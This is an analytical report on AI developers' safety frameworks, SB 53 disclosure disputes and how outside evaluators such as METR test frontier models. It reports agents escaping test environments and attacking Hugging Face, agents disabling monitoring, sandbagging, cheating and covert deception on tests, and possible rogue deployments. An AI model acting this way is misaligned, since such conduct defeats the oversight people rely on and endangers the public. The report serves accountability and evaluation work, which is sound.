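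The card itself contained some evidence of autonomy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tested the model before release, saw it keep making meaningful progress on difficult hacking tasks, with new results still emerging after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens. The center's specialists took part in the testing, so this doesn't establish that the model could have worked alone for that long, but it makes a confident "no" harder to defend.

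California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling has followed. The argument came up again after the Hugging Face attack in July. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that the models responsible clearly had long-range autonomy. They had reportedly operated independently for days, which is a good reason to demand the safeguards for those models. But they were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so they don't show what that model could do in February.

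A formal case might fail even if the Midas Project's reading of the framework is correct. Months before the dispute, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* that the framework doesn't firmly commit OpenAI to any such practices. OpenAI did report the capability it had found, so the complaint is about what it did next and about an autonomy assessment it may not have been able to make.

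### The missing tiers for GPT-5.6 and Astra

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the risk that a model evades human control (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, covers this risk under the heading "loss of control". Its other categories are cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI then published no risk tier in any of these categories for its next three major releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It compared the releases' system cards with the framework, and alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards don't mention the tiers.

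Forlini describes the framework as a promise to give each new model a tier from one to three in every category. But under the text, OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it has no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI promises to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting when a model launches, but doesn't explicitly promise to publish the tier itself.

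Another sentence in the framework better supports the Midas Project's case. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it did so for Astra, it had a result to report, because SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. This argument doesn't depend on whether the framework promised a tier.

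OpenAI did publish assessments of these models under the older Preparedness Framework, as it had promised to do with each frontier release in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The two frameworks overlap, so the missing tiers matter more in some categories than in others:

| Category in the governance framework | Nearest category in the Preparedness Framework | What a reader still lacks |
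|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cybersecurity | Very little, because Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Biological and chemical | Radiological and nuclear threats |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Any assessment, though OpenAI has set no tiers |
| Loss of control | AI self-improvement | Deception, evading oversight and unauthorised action |

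Readers can infer Astra's tier for cyber offence (Tier 3) from OpenAI's Critical rating in cybersecurity, but they cannot infer its tier for loss of control in the same way. A model would reach Tier 2 for loss of control if it did the work of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and could reliably evade detection, even when its developer monitors its written reasoning. A good self-improvement assessment would not establish whether Astra could do that.

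Later disclosures make the omission look worse. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Neither disclosure is enough to assign a tier, because an agent can escape a badly sealed test without being able to avoid detection reliably, and OpenAI did eventually detect the incidents it counted. But an assessment of loss of control would have been the natural place to discuss the risk of such incidents.

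OpenAI said again that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the governance framework explains how the company's practices fit particular regulations. This explanation accounts for the cybersecurity tier but not for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess.

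A more charitable explanation is that OpenAI has no reliable way to assign the tier. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis of OpenAI's policy proposals, states that metrics for loss of control do not yet exist, and OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. If so, OpenAI could have published a statement that it had tried to assess Astra and couldn't place it in a tier. That would have told readers more than the card did, and the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" would have allowed this.

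No regulator has publicly decided whether the missing tiers broke the law. When California subpoenaed OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents, the state's justice department was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information about the Hugging Face incident (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

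California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). The most relevant allegation is that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its model development and testing. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. No court has ruled on the claims.

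### Google's late and borrowed evaluations

Google has faced two complaints about the timing of its evaluations. In 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing the model card. Google had promised under the Seoul commitments to maintain and follow a safety framework, but the model's safety results were not public until the card appeared.

The delay still mattered, because Reed and colleagues later found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's published biology scores were near expert level, and people were using the model before anyone outside Google could make that comparison. California had no law against such a delay at the time, but SB 53 now prohibits it.

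The second complaint concerns Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer reasoning about a problem. Gallagher quotes Google's safety framework, in which the company commits to new evaluations if an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

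The Midas Project saw the jump in Deep Think's scores and asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the project asked again, Google added that "additional safety evaluations" had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which would mean that the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

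The suspicion that Deep Think ran on a new model is reasonable, but the scores don't prove it. Deep Think's score was about 2.7 times Gemini 3 Pro's. OpenAI got a slightly larger increase on ARC-AGI-3 by changing only the software around GPT-5.6 Sol, and extra reasoning time might produce a similar increase for Gemini. The earlier version of Deep Think would be a fairer comparison than Gemini 3 Pro in its ordinary mode. The release of Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later is better evidence for a new model, though it is still circumstantial.

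Google's first reply would be inadequate even if it were true, because the commitment that Gallagher quotes depends on how much performance improves, whatever the cause. If the same model performs much better when it reasons for longer, testing it without the extra reasoning underestimates what users can now do with it. Google's second reply is more useful, because a private evaluation could satisfy a commitment to evaluate. But outsiders can't tell when Google ran the extra tests, which dangers they covered, or how Deep Think scored.

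An enormous gain on ARC-AGI-2 shows that a model's earlier evaluation might be out of date, and Google had promised to reassess in that situation. The gain doesn't show that the model has become more dangerous, because ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles.

No regulator has published a finding. If Deep Think was running on a new model, SB 53 would probably have required a report on 12 February, six weeks after the law took effect. The legal case is weaker if it was running on Gemini 3 Pro. Google could resolve most of the dispute by naming the underlying model and publishing the dates of the additional evaluations.

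### xAI's limit on lying

xAI set the clearest limit in any of these disputes. According to Gallagher, the company published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, six months after the deadline xAI had set itself. Under the new rule, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty.

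One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. This was above the 50% limit, so anyone could see the conflict without an investigation. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

The rule, as Gallagher describes it, had no exception for coding models. Honesty matters in a coding agent because programmers rely on it to report accurately on its own work, such as whether the tests passed. The argument for an exception is that a MASK score may not predict much about how a model writes software. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control may be greater with agents than with chatbots. xAI could have written an exception into the framework a week earlier if it disagreed.

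xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher says had an "honesty rate" of 49%, just below the limit. Since the limit is on lying, the figure is presumably the share of lies. A score that close to a limit invites questions about margins of error and about whether xAI trained the model to do better on this test, but it isn't evidence of either problem. No regulator has publicly ruled on Grok Code Fast 1, which came out before SB 53 took effect.

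MASK also differs from most tests in safety frameworks because it measures how a model behaves, while capability thresholds concern what a model can do. A model that lies 72% of the time may be no more capable than one that lies 49%. xAI also published the score when it released the model. So the company broke a deployment rule, at least on a plain reading, but didn't underreport a capability milestone.

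### Four kinds of failure

The same evidence would not settle all of these disputes, because the companies are accused of different things:

| Case | Kind of failure alleged | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed wording | Drafts of the disputed clause, and the autonomy results |
| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | Missing document | OpenAI's loss-of-control assessments, if it made them |
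| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Missing document, later supplied | Already settled, since the card came after the release |
| Deep Think | Old evaluation reused | The name of the underlying model, and the dates and results of the extra tests |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Rule not applied | Any exception for coding models that xAI wrote before it had the score |

A missing document is the easiest failure to establish, because anyone can check whether it has been published. But its absence is little evidence about the model, since publishing on time is not a reliable sign that a company is careful.

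Disputes over a framework's wording are harder to resolve because, as Gallagher points out, no independent body exists to decide what a framework means before a model ships. An auditor checking OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex would likewise have to decide first whether the framework required them. Gallagher compares this with US financial reporting, where a specialist nonprofit writes the accounting standards under a federal regulator's supervision, so companies don't write the rules for their own audits. As a smaller step, developers could name in advance someone outside the company to interpret their frameworks.

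Reused evaluations are probably the most likely of the four to conceal a dangerous ability by accident, because a company can honestly believe that an update is minor and never run the test that would have shown otherwise. In the Deep Think case, the warning came from an unrelated benchmark that Google advertised. An update that improved a model's knowledge of virology might produce no such public warning.

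### Whether anyone hid a capability

None of these disputes is a proven case of a hidden capability. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3-Codex might be High in cybersecurity and that Astra was Critical. Google advertised Deep Think's score, and xAI's result on MASK was public. The Midas Project has shown that some published assessments were late, incomplete or hard to reconcile with the company's promises, which is less serious than hiding a capability. The main remaining unknown is Astra's loss-of-control assessment, for which there may be no result.

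A better candidate is the pair of models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, GPT-5.6 and a more capable prototype. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity and had published no rating for the prototype. On 25 July, Nolan reported that several safety experts thought the attack met OpenAI's definition of Critical. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating would have required it to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Calvin thought the prototype looked "awfully like" a Critical model, and Johnston said a plain reading of the definition supported this. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating, but said it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and would publish a technical report.

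OpenAI could argue that its model did not meet the definition of Critical. Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used in the attack might not have been severe enough, and that a model might have to take control of the core of an operating system to qualify. But a model can also qualify by carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. That criterion depends less on the severity of each flaw than on how well defended Hugging Face was and how original the attack was. The agents used both stolen credentials, an old technique, and a previously unknown flaw.

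It also matters which model carried out the attack. If GPT-5.6 Sol could have done it alone, OpenAI probably rated a released model too low. If only the prototype could have done it, OpenAI may have had a Critical model without saying so. The framework would have required safeguards for the prototype during development, but OpenAI had promised to publish its findings only when it released a model, so it would not have had to tell anyone that the prototype had reached the threshold.

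Proving concealment would also require showing that OpenAI knew about the ability before the attack. The California Attorney General alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped from the test environment. Ignoring the signs would be much closer to concealment than missing them, and the state has not yet had to prove either. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

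The state may not have the evidence yet. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attorney general's office says it doesn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its "detailed questions". OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to do so. A nonprofit that relies on press inquiries is unlikely to get answers that an office with subpoena powers is still waiting for.

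The July models are a plausible case of a threshold crossing that OpenAI either failed to recognise or failed to report, but the evidence so far doesn't show which. Critics can also overstate a developer's findings. In August, Park wrote in *OpenAI Pauses Astra at ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that internal evaluations had found that Astra crossed into Critical, but OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule this out.

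### Why the open companies get caught

Most of these complaints depended on a published rule and a published fact that seemed to conflict with it. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had published both its rating of the model and its interpretation of the rule. It could ask about Deep Think because Google had published the score. xAI is the clearest example. While its framework consisted largely of placeholders, there was little in it to violate. After the company set a numerical limit, its next release exceeded that limit within a week.

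The number of complaints against a company is therefore a poor measure of how much it hides. A developer with a vague framework and a system card that gives little detail could have a worse record than any of these companies and never appear on a watchdog's list. The list also covers only what one small organisation chose to examine.

Being caught may encourage developers to publish less. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control are more specific than anything the law required, and they gave the Midas Project something to look for. If companies respond by writing looser frameworks, there will be fewer disputes and less to learn from them. A regulator could reduce this incentive by treating disclosed breaches more leniently than undisclosed ones and by setting a minimum level of detail for frameworks.

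## Testing by outside evaluators before release

Watchdogs such as the Midas Project work from what a developer has already published. External evaluators get the model from the developer before release, sometimes with internal information that the public never gets. This makes outside testing the most direct way to catch a capability that the developer's own tests missed. But the developer decides who tests the model, for how long and with what access, so failing to find a capability can be weak evidence that the model lacks it.

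### From invitation to system card

An engagement starts when the developer invites an evaluator. METR lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023 on a page called *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. It worked with the developer on 12 of them, all covering models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover Chinese models that anyone can download. METR accepts no payment, though companies supply access and the tokens it uses. A displeased developer can't withhold a fee, but it can decline to invite METR next time.

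Developers bring in outside evaluators for three purposes, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). An evaluator may confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. It may design different tests to check whether the developer's conclusion still holds. Or it may supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks, which doesn't involve checking the developer's judgement. If a system card names outside testers but doesn't describe their task, readers can't tell which of these purposes they served.

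The Forum suggests that developers match the depth of outside testing to the risk. Targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far below its thresholds, while a model near one might also need independent tests. This makes sense when few organisations can do the work, but it relies on the developer's own assessment of how near the model is to a threshold. If weak elicitation leads a company to place a dangerous model far below a threshold, the company will also ask for the lightest outside check. Companies could guard against this by occasionally commissioning full outside testing of a model that looks harmless.

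Next, the developer chooses which version to share. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version and a "railfree" one, along with the model's raw reasoning, all through an API (an interface for sending requests to a model over the internet). It also sent updated answers to a risk questionnaire and a guide to setting up its coding harness.

Results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, show how much the version matters. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 took covert actions at an average rate of 2.46% across 24 test environments, while the "helpful-only" version did so at 28.36%. These rates measure behaviour, but the choice of version can also hide an ability.

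The evaluator then has a few days to a few weeks to test the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The developer usually reads an evaluator's report before publication. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An evaluator that can publish separately can correct its results without waiting for the developer to revise the system card. Apollo's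 own account of GPT-5 gave slightly lower deception rates than OpenAI's system card because Apollo had since tightened its definition of a covert action in one environment.

The developer decides what to do with the findings, and the evaluator has no veto. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments complement a company's internal process and do not replace it. Timing further limits the evaluator's influence. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before publishing the evaluation. A finding that arrives in the last week can still change a safeguard or a paragraph of the system card, but stopping a launch at that point would be much more expensive.

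### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make access arrangements easier to describe and compare. Each level includes everything in the one below it.

| | AL1: black-box | AL2: grey-box | AL3: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Send requests, read answers and reasoning, use versions without safety training, switch filters off | Train the model on the evaluator's own data, see the probability of each piece of output | See and change the model's internal states, train it towards any goal |
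| Information | System prompt, tools, broad topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | How the developer ran its tests, and the model's settings in use | Full internal test reports and transcripts, detailed contents of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| What it can reveal | Obvious dangers and a rough level of ability | Abilities that prompting alone doesn't bring out, and rare answers | Dangers that don't show up in the model's answers, possibly including sandbagging |
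| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or when the release depends on the result |

AL1 gives an evaluator more access than an ordinary customer gets, including the raw reasoning, which often lets the evaluator tell whether a model refused a task, held back or couldn't do it. But the evaluator can try only a small share of the possible requests, so the result depends heavily on which ones it thinks of.

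The probabilities available at AL2 partly solve this. Suppose a dangerous answer is five tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 25%. The model will then produce the whole answer about once in a thousand attempts (0.25^5). At that rate, as in Kaur's example, 520 samples would probably miss it, but an evaluator who can see the probabilities can calculate the figure directly. This works for short answers that the evaluator already knows, but it helps much less with a long hacking task, which a model could complete in many different ways.

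At AL2, evaluators can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples, which can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't. At AL3, they can examine the numbers inside the model as it runs and may find signs that it is concealing something. Charnock and colleagues cite promising results from this method on openly available models, but as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed one.

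For capability thresholds, the step from AL1 to AL2 may matter more than the step from AL2 to AL3. In Taylor and colleagues' small auditing game, training recovered hidden abilities more reliably than inspection identified the sandbagging models, though better tools for reading a model's internals could change this. An evaluator who needs to know the most a model can do, and is less concerned with why it scored low, should ask for fine-tuning first.

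### What the EU Code and AEF-1 ask for

Charnock and colleagues match one access level to each of the Code's three standards of practice. AL1 corresponds to "best practice", the technique developers already accept as best. AL2 corresponds to "the state of the art", and AL3 to "more innovative" methods that go beyond it.

AL1 has been interpreted as the minimum under the Code, partly because major developers already allow black-box testing before release. The Code also requires signatories to let outsiders study the least restricted versions of a model, including their reasoning, after it goes on the market, and sharing those versions earlier should carry similar risks. It also lists 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

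This is one reading of a text that Charnock and colleagues call open to interpretation, and they note that following "best practice" doesn't guarantee compliance. Tying a standard to common practice also gives companies some control over it, because "best practice" would become less demanding if every developer offered outsiders less. The 20-day norm is harder to weaken because the Code states it as a number, which also makes the shortfall easy to see. The external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, a quarter of the norm.

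AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for an outside evaluation. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, the evaluator must have "sufficient technical access" to assess the particular characteristic in question. The Forum also recommends that evaluators get, where relevant:

- the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model)
- information about the training process and data
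- the results of earlier internal tests
- known vulnerabilities
- the ability to fine-tune the model, if its users will be able to.

Under the sufficiency condition, the access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being tested. An evaluator could use a plain API to check whether a model answers a set of virology questions, but would have to try training the model to check a claim that nobody could train it into a better weapons adviser. AEF-1 doesn't say concretely when each kind of access is necessary, so a developer and an evaluator could still disagree about what is sufficient. A report would cover most of what a reader needs if it gave the access level and explained why that was enough for the claim.

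### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

In its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR went beyond test scores and tried to judge whether the model, or others in the near future, posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR had access to the model at least three weeks before release. It concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create such a risk through automated AI research or through models copying themselves and operating beyond anyone's control.

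A low score would support this conclusion only if GPT-5 was trying to do well. METR therefore used AI to review the model's reasoning during the tests, as it explains in a *Progress Report* (2025). The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and also found many cases of cheating. Finding the cheating is mildly reassuring because it shows that the review could catch some kinds of misconduct, though it might still have missed a model that was trying to keep signs of misconduct out of its reasoning.

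Other METR research from that summer helps show when such a review should work. Researchers gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model had to reason to use a clue, its written reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that it had done so. Planning to fail certain tests without arousing suspicion would probably take some reasoning too, and so leave evidence in what the model writes. But a habit of answering certain questions wrongly, learned in training, might need no reasoning, so a review could miss it.

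METR also needed information that it couldn't get through an API, so OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that the test scores and the review of the reasoning weren't misleading. The public can't assess the answers as METR could. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said that METR had redacted some material from the published report: some details and wording of the checklist, longer extracts of GPT-5's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. He said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

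The evaluation therefore still relied partly on OpenAI's own statements. Evaluators need to know whether a developer has penalised a model in training for what it writes in its reasoning. If it has, the model may have learned to leave out incriminating thoughts, and a clean transcript is weak evidence of good behaviour. In its later report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR praised OpenAI for refraining from this kind of training, but an evaluator who can only send requests to a finished model can't verify how the company trained it.

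Still, a checklist is better than an open-ended conversation, where omissions are hard to identify, because it produces specific answers that could later prove false. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI has also given METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement is easy for a company to provide and reveals no secrets, but it covers only the tests the company chose to run, and the company decides what counts as a contradiction.

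In November 2025, METR built on its GPT-5 conclusions to judge GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes) and found no changes to the model's architecture, training incentives or available tools that would matter for risk. Building on earlier work avoids needlessly re-examining everything for each update, but a wrong answer on the August GPT-5 checklist could have weakened the November conclusion even if METR ran its new tests perfectly.

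### METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5

The evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 was narrower. METR (2026) had API access for 10 business days, half the Code's norm, and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, and another tested conceptual reasoning against a set of rated arguments. METR called the work preliminary and didn't try to assess the model's alignment.

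METR considered whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Tests of the model can help answer the first question, but an evaluator needs records or testimony from inside Anthropic to answer the second.

Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final text for the system card. METR stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic reported in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI, and added that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". The two statements are compatible, but a hurried reader could easily take "consistent with" to mean that outside evaluators had checked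 the threshold and agreed that the model was below it. Anthropic's launch announcement named METR and Frontier Design as external evaluators but gave even less indication of how limited METR's task had been.

METR asked different questions about different models, so the two evaluations don't reliably show which company is more open. The GPT-5 evaluation gave better evidence on whether the scores could be trusted, because METR investigated sandbagging and asked OpenAI about facts behind the scores. In the Opus 5.5 evaluation, METR had a short time to test the model and examined whether AI is already speeding up its own development, a question that matters more as models improve.

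METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill but has still criticised the company. Anthropic gave METR access to Opus 5.5 only months after METR published its unfavourable *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. This is one company's response to one review, so it is limited evidence that evaluators can criticise developers without losing access, especially as METR is well known and dropping it would attract attention. A smaller evaluator might feel less secure about publishing criticism.

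### Testing by government institutes

Government evaluators can test for dangers that a private body can't safely or legally examine. Developers may lack the classified knowledge needed to tell whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test in classified settings with experts from across the government, and developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Outsiders generally see a model only when its release is near, so CAISI is a partial exception.

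The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, and in 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 jointly with its American counterpart. OpenAI and Anthropic have also let the two institutes examine the filters that block dangerous requests. According to Charnock and colleagues, the companies shared several versions of these filters, details of their design, known vulnerabilities and the scores the filters assigned to messages. With that information, an institute can aim its attacks at the weakest points, while an ordinary tester would have to guess where they are. However, government evaluators don't always get more time than others, and the UK institute had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

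Both institutes depend on developers' cooperation. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the arrangements as voluntary and says they cover every major American frontier lab, though Meta was not among the five companies. At that point Congress had not passed any of the draft legislation that would give the centre permanent legal standing. California's SB 53 doesn't make outside testing mandatory either, because a developer can satisfy its disclosure rule on third-party testing by reporting that there was none.

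The American arrangements have since become harder for outsiders to follow. In August 2026, weeks after AI agents breached several companies, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The White House had still not published it in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, nobody outside the process can check which models the framework covers, when a developer should submit one, or what happens after a worrying result.

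By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Closer ties to the White House could give a serious finding more weight, but they could also expose the testers to political pressure. The administration has been in open conflict with Anthropic, one of the companies the centre tests. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, and Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job of running the centre after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about Burns's ties to the company.

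The clearest public difference between a government institute's evidence and a developer's conclusion concerns GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy. The American centre's observations fit poorly with OpenAI's conclusion, but the centre didn't rule on OpenAI's threshold, so this wasn't a formal disagreement. To its credit, OpenAI reported the observations in its own system card, which is how the public learned of the difference.

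More differences of this kind are likely wherever the institutes test for longer than the developers do. In the UK institute's hacking exercises, models were still improving when they reached the token limit. A company that stopped testing well short of that limit would report a lower ability, even if everyone acted honestly.

### Which restrictions are justified

Developers have sound security reasons to limit evaluators' deepest access to their models. An evaluator who can see a model's output probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, and one with access to its internal states might reconstruct part of the model. Evaluators also learn how to get around safeguards, and those who work with several companies could unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. The danger from a leak grows with the model's abilities. A version of Astra without its cyber safeguards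 would be a serious weapon for an attacker, so a small nonprofit may need much better security to test it than it needed for GPT-5.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. Evaluators can fine-tune a model or read its probabilities through an API while the model stays on the company's servers. For more sensitive work, developers could use monitored rooms, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, as other industries do. They conclude that frontier developers could provide AL2 now. That seems right for fine-tuning and probabilities, which companies have offered in some form before. The case for AL3 is less settled, because the evidence for its benefits comes from open models and it carries the largest security risks.

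Security is a weaker explanation for short testing periods. If the model stays on the company's servers, 20 days of access don't create much more security risk than ten. The main drawbacks of a longer period are the staff time needed to supervise the evaluators and a possible delay to the release. But evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' research abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. This makes the problem worse, because a testing period that was long enough for last year's model may be too short for this year's.

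If the testing window is extended to 20 days, the developer may keep training the model during that time, so the evaluator could certify a different version from the one released. Starting later solves this but leaves less time for testing. Developers could instead share a near-final version early and give evaluators a few days at the end to repeat their most important tests on the release version. If the scores changed noticeably, evaluators could no longer rely on the earlier results.

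Control over publication is the hardest restriction to defend. A developer has a right to remove trade secrets and instructions that would help an attacker, but it doesn't need the right to stop an evaluator from saying that it disagrees with the company's conclusion, which reveals neither. METR believes it is reasonable for developers to review reports for sensitive details, and values being able to try out these arrangements without the friction of formal oversight. That is a fair reason for flexible contracts, since a company that feared hostile publicity might share nothing. But a contract could let the developer remove confidential facts while guaranteeing the evaluator's right to publish its overall conclusion and say how much the developer removed.

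Better terms would not solve the timing problem. In the earlier example of a model that crosses a threshold in February and goes on sale in August, an evaluator given the full 20 business days before release would start in early July, five months after the crossing. The evaluator might well find the capability and could stop the company from releasing the model under a false description, but it couldn't tell that the report was late unless it saw the dates of the company's own tests. If the company kept the model for its own staff, it might never invite an evaluator, because it would have no release to prepare for.

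## Examining unreleased models and company records

An outside evaluator can test only the model that a developer hands over. If the developer has a stronger one, even a thorough evaluation will miss it. Financial auditors call this the completeness problem. They can check that the items on a company's list exist by inspecting them, but checking that the list leaves nothing out is much harder.

An entity-level assessment reviews a whole company at intervals, including its unreleased models and its records. The records also help detect late reports, because test logs show when a model crossed a threshold, even if the model is never released. METR has run two such assessments, one across four companies and one at Anthropic alone.

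### METR's four-company pilot

METR, a nonprofit, announced in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it would assess each company "as an entity" and combine the results into public reports on the industry. It ran the pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave the nonprofit access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

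METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. The agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't protect a large one from a company actively looking for it.

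METR's executive summary calls the models it tested the companies' most capable, but it doesn't explain how METR checked this or how far ahead they were of the models on sale. METR also tested public models, so it had material for a comparison. But it avoided inviting capability comparisons between companies, and publishing the gap for each company would have invited them.

Without an inventory of every model in training, an evaluator has to rely largely on the company's word about which model is "most capable." Even an honest company could find that term hard to apply, because it might have one model that is best at hacking and another that is best at biology, or an unfinished model that already beats the finished one. Which model is most capable can also change within weeks. Anthropic's staff got Claude Mythos Preview about six weeks before its announcement in early April, so Anthropic's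 best model probably changed during METR's four-week window.

The questionnaires had a similar weakness. METR had to show how each question related to the risk of misaligned AI, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. This process suits an evaluator who already knows what to look for, such as a design that would hide a model's reasoning, but it is a poor way to learn about a project that nobody outside the company has imagined.

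METR also described several limits on the pilot's independence:

- Any company could leave silently before it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.
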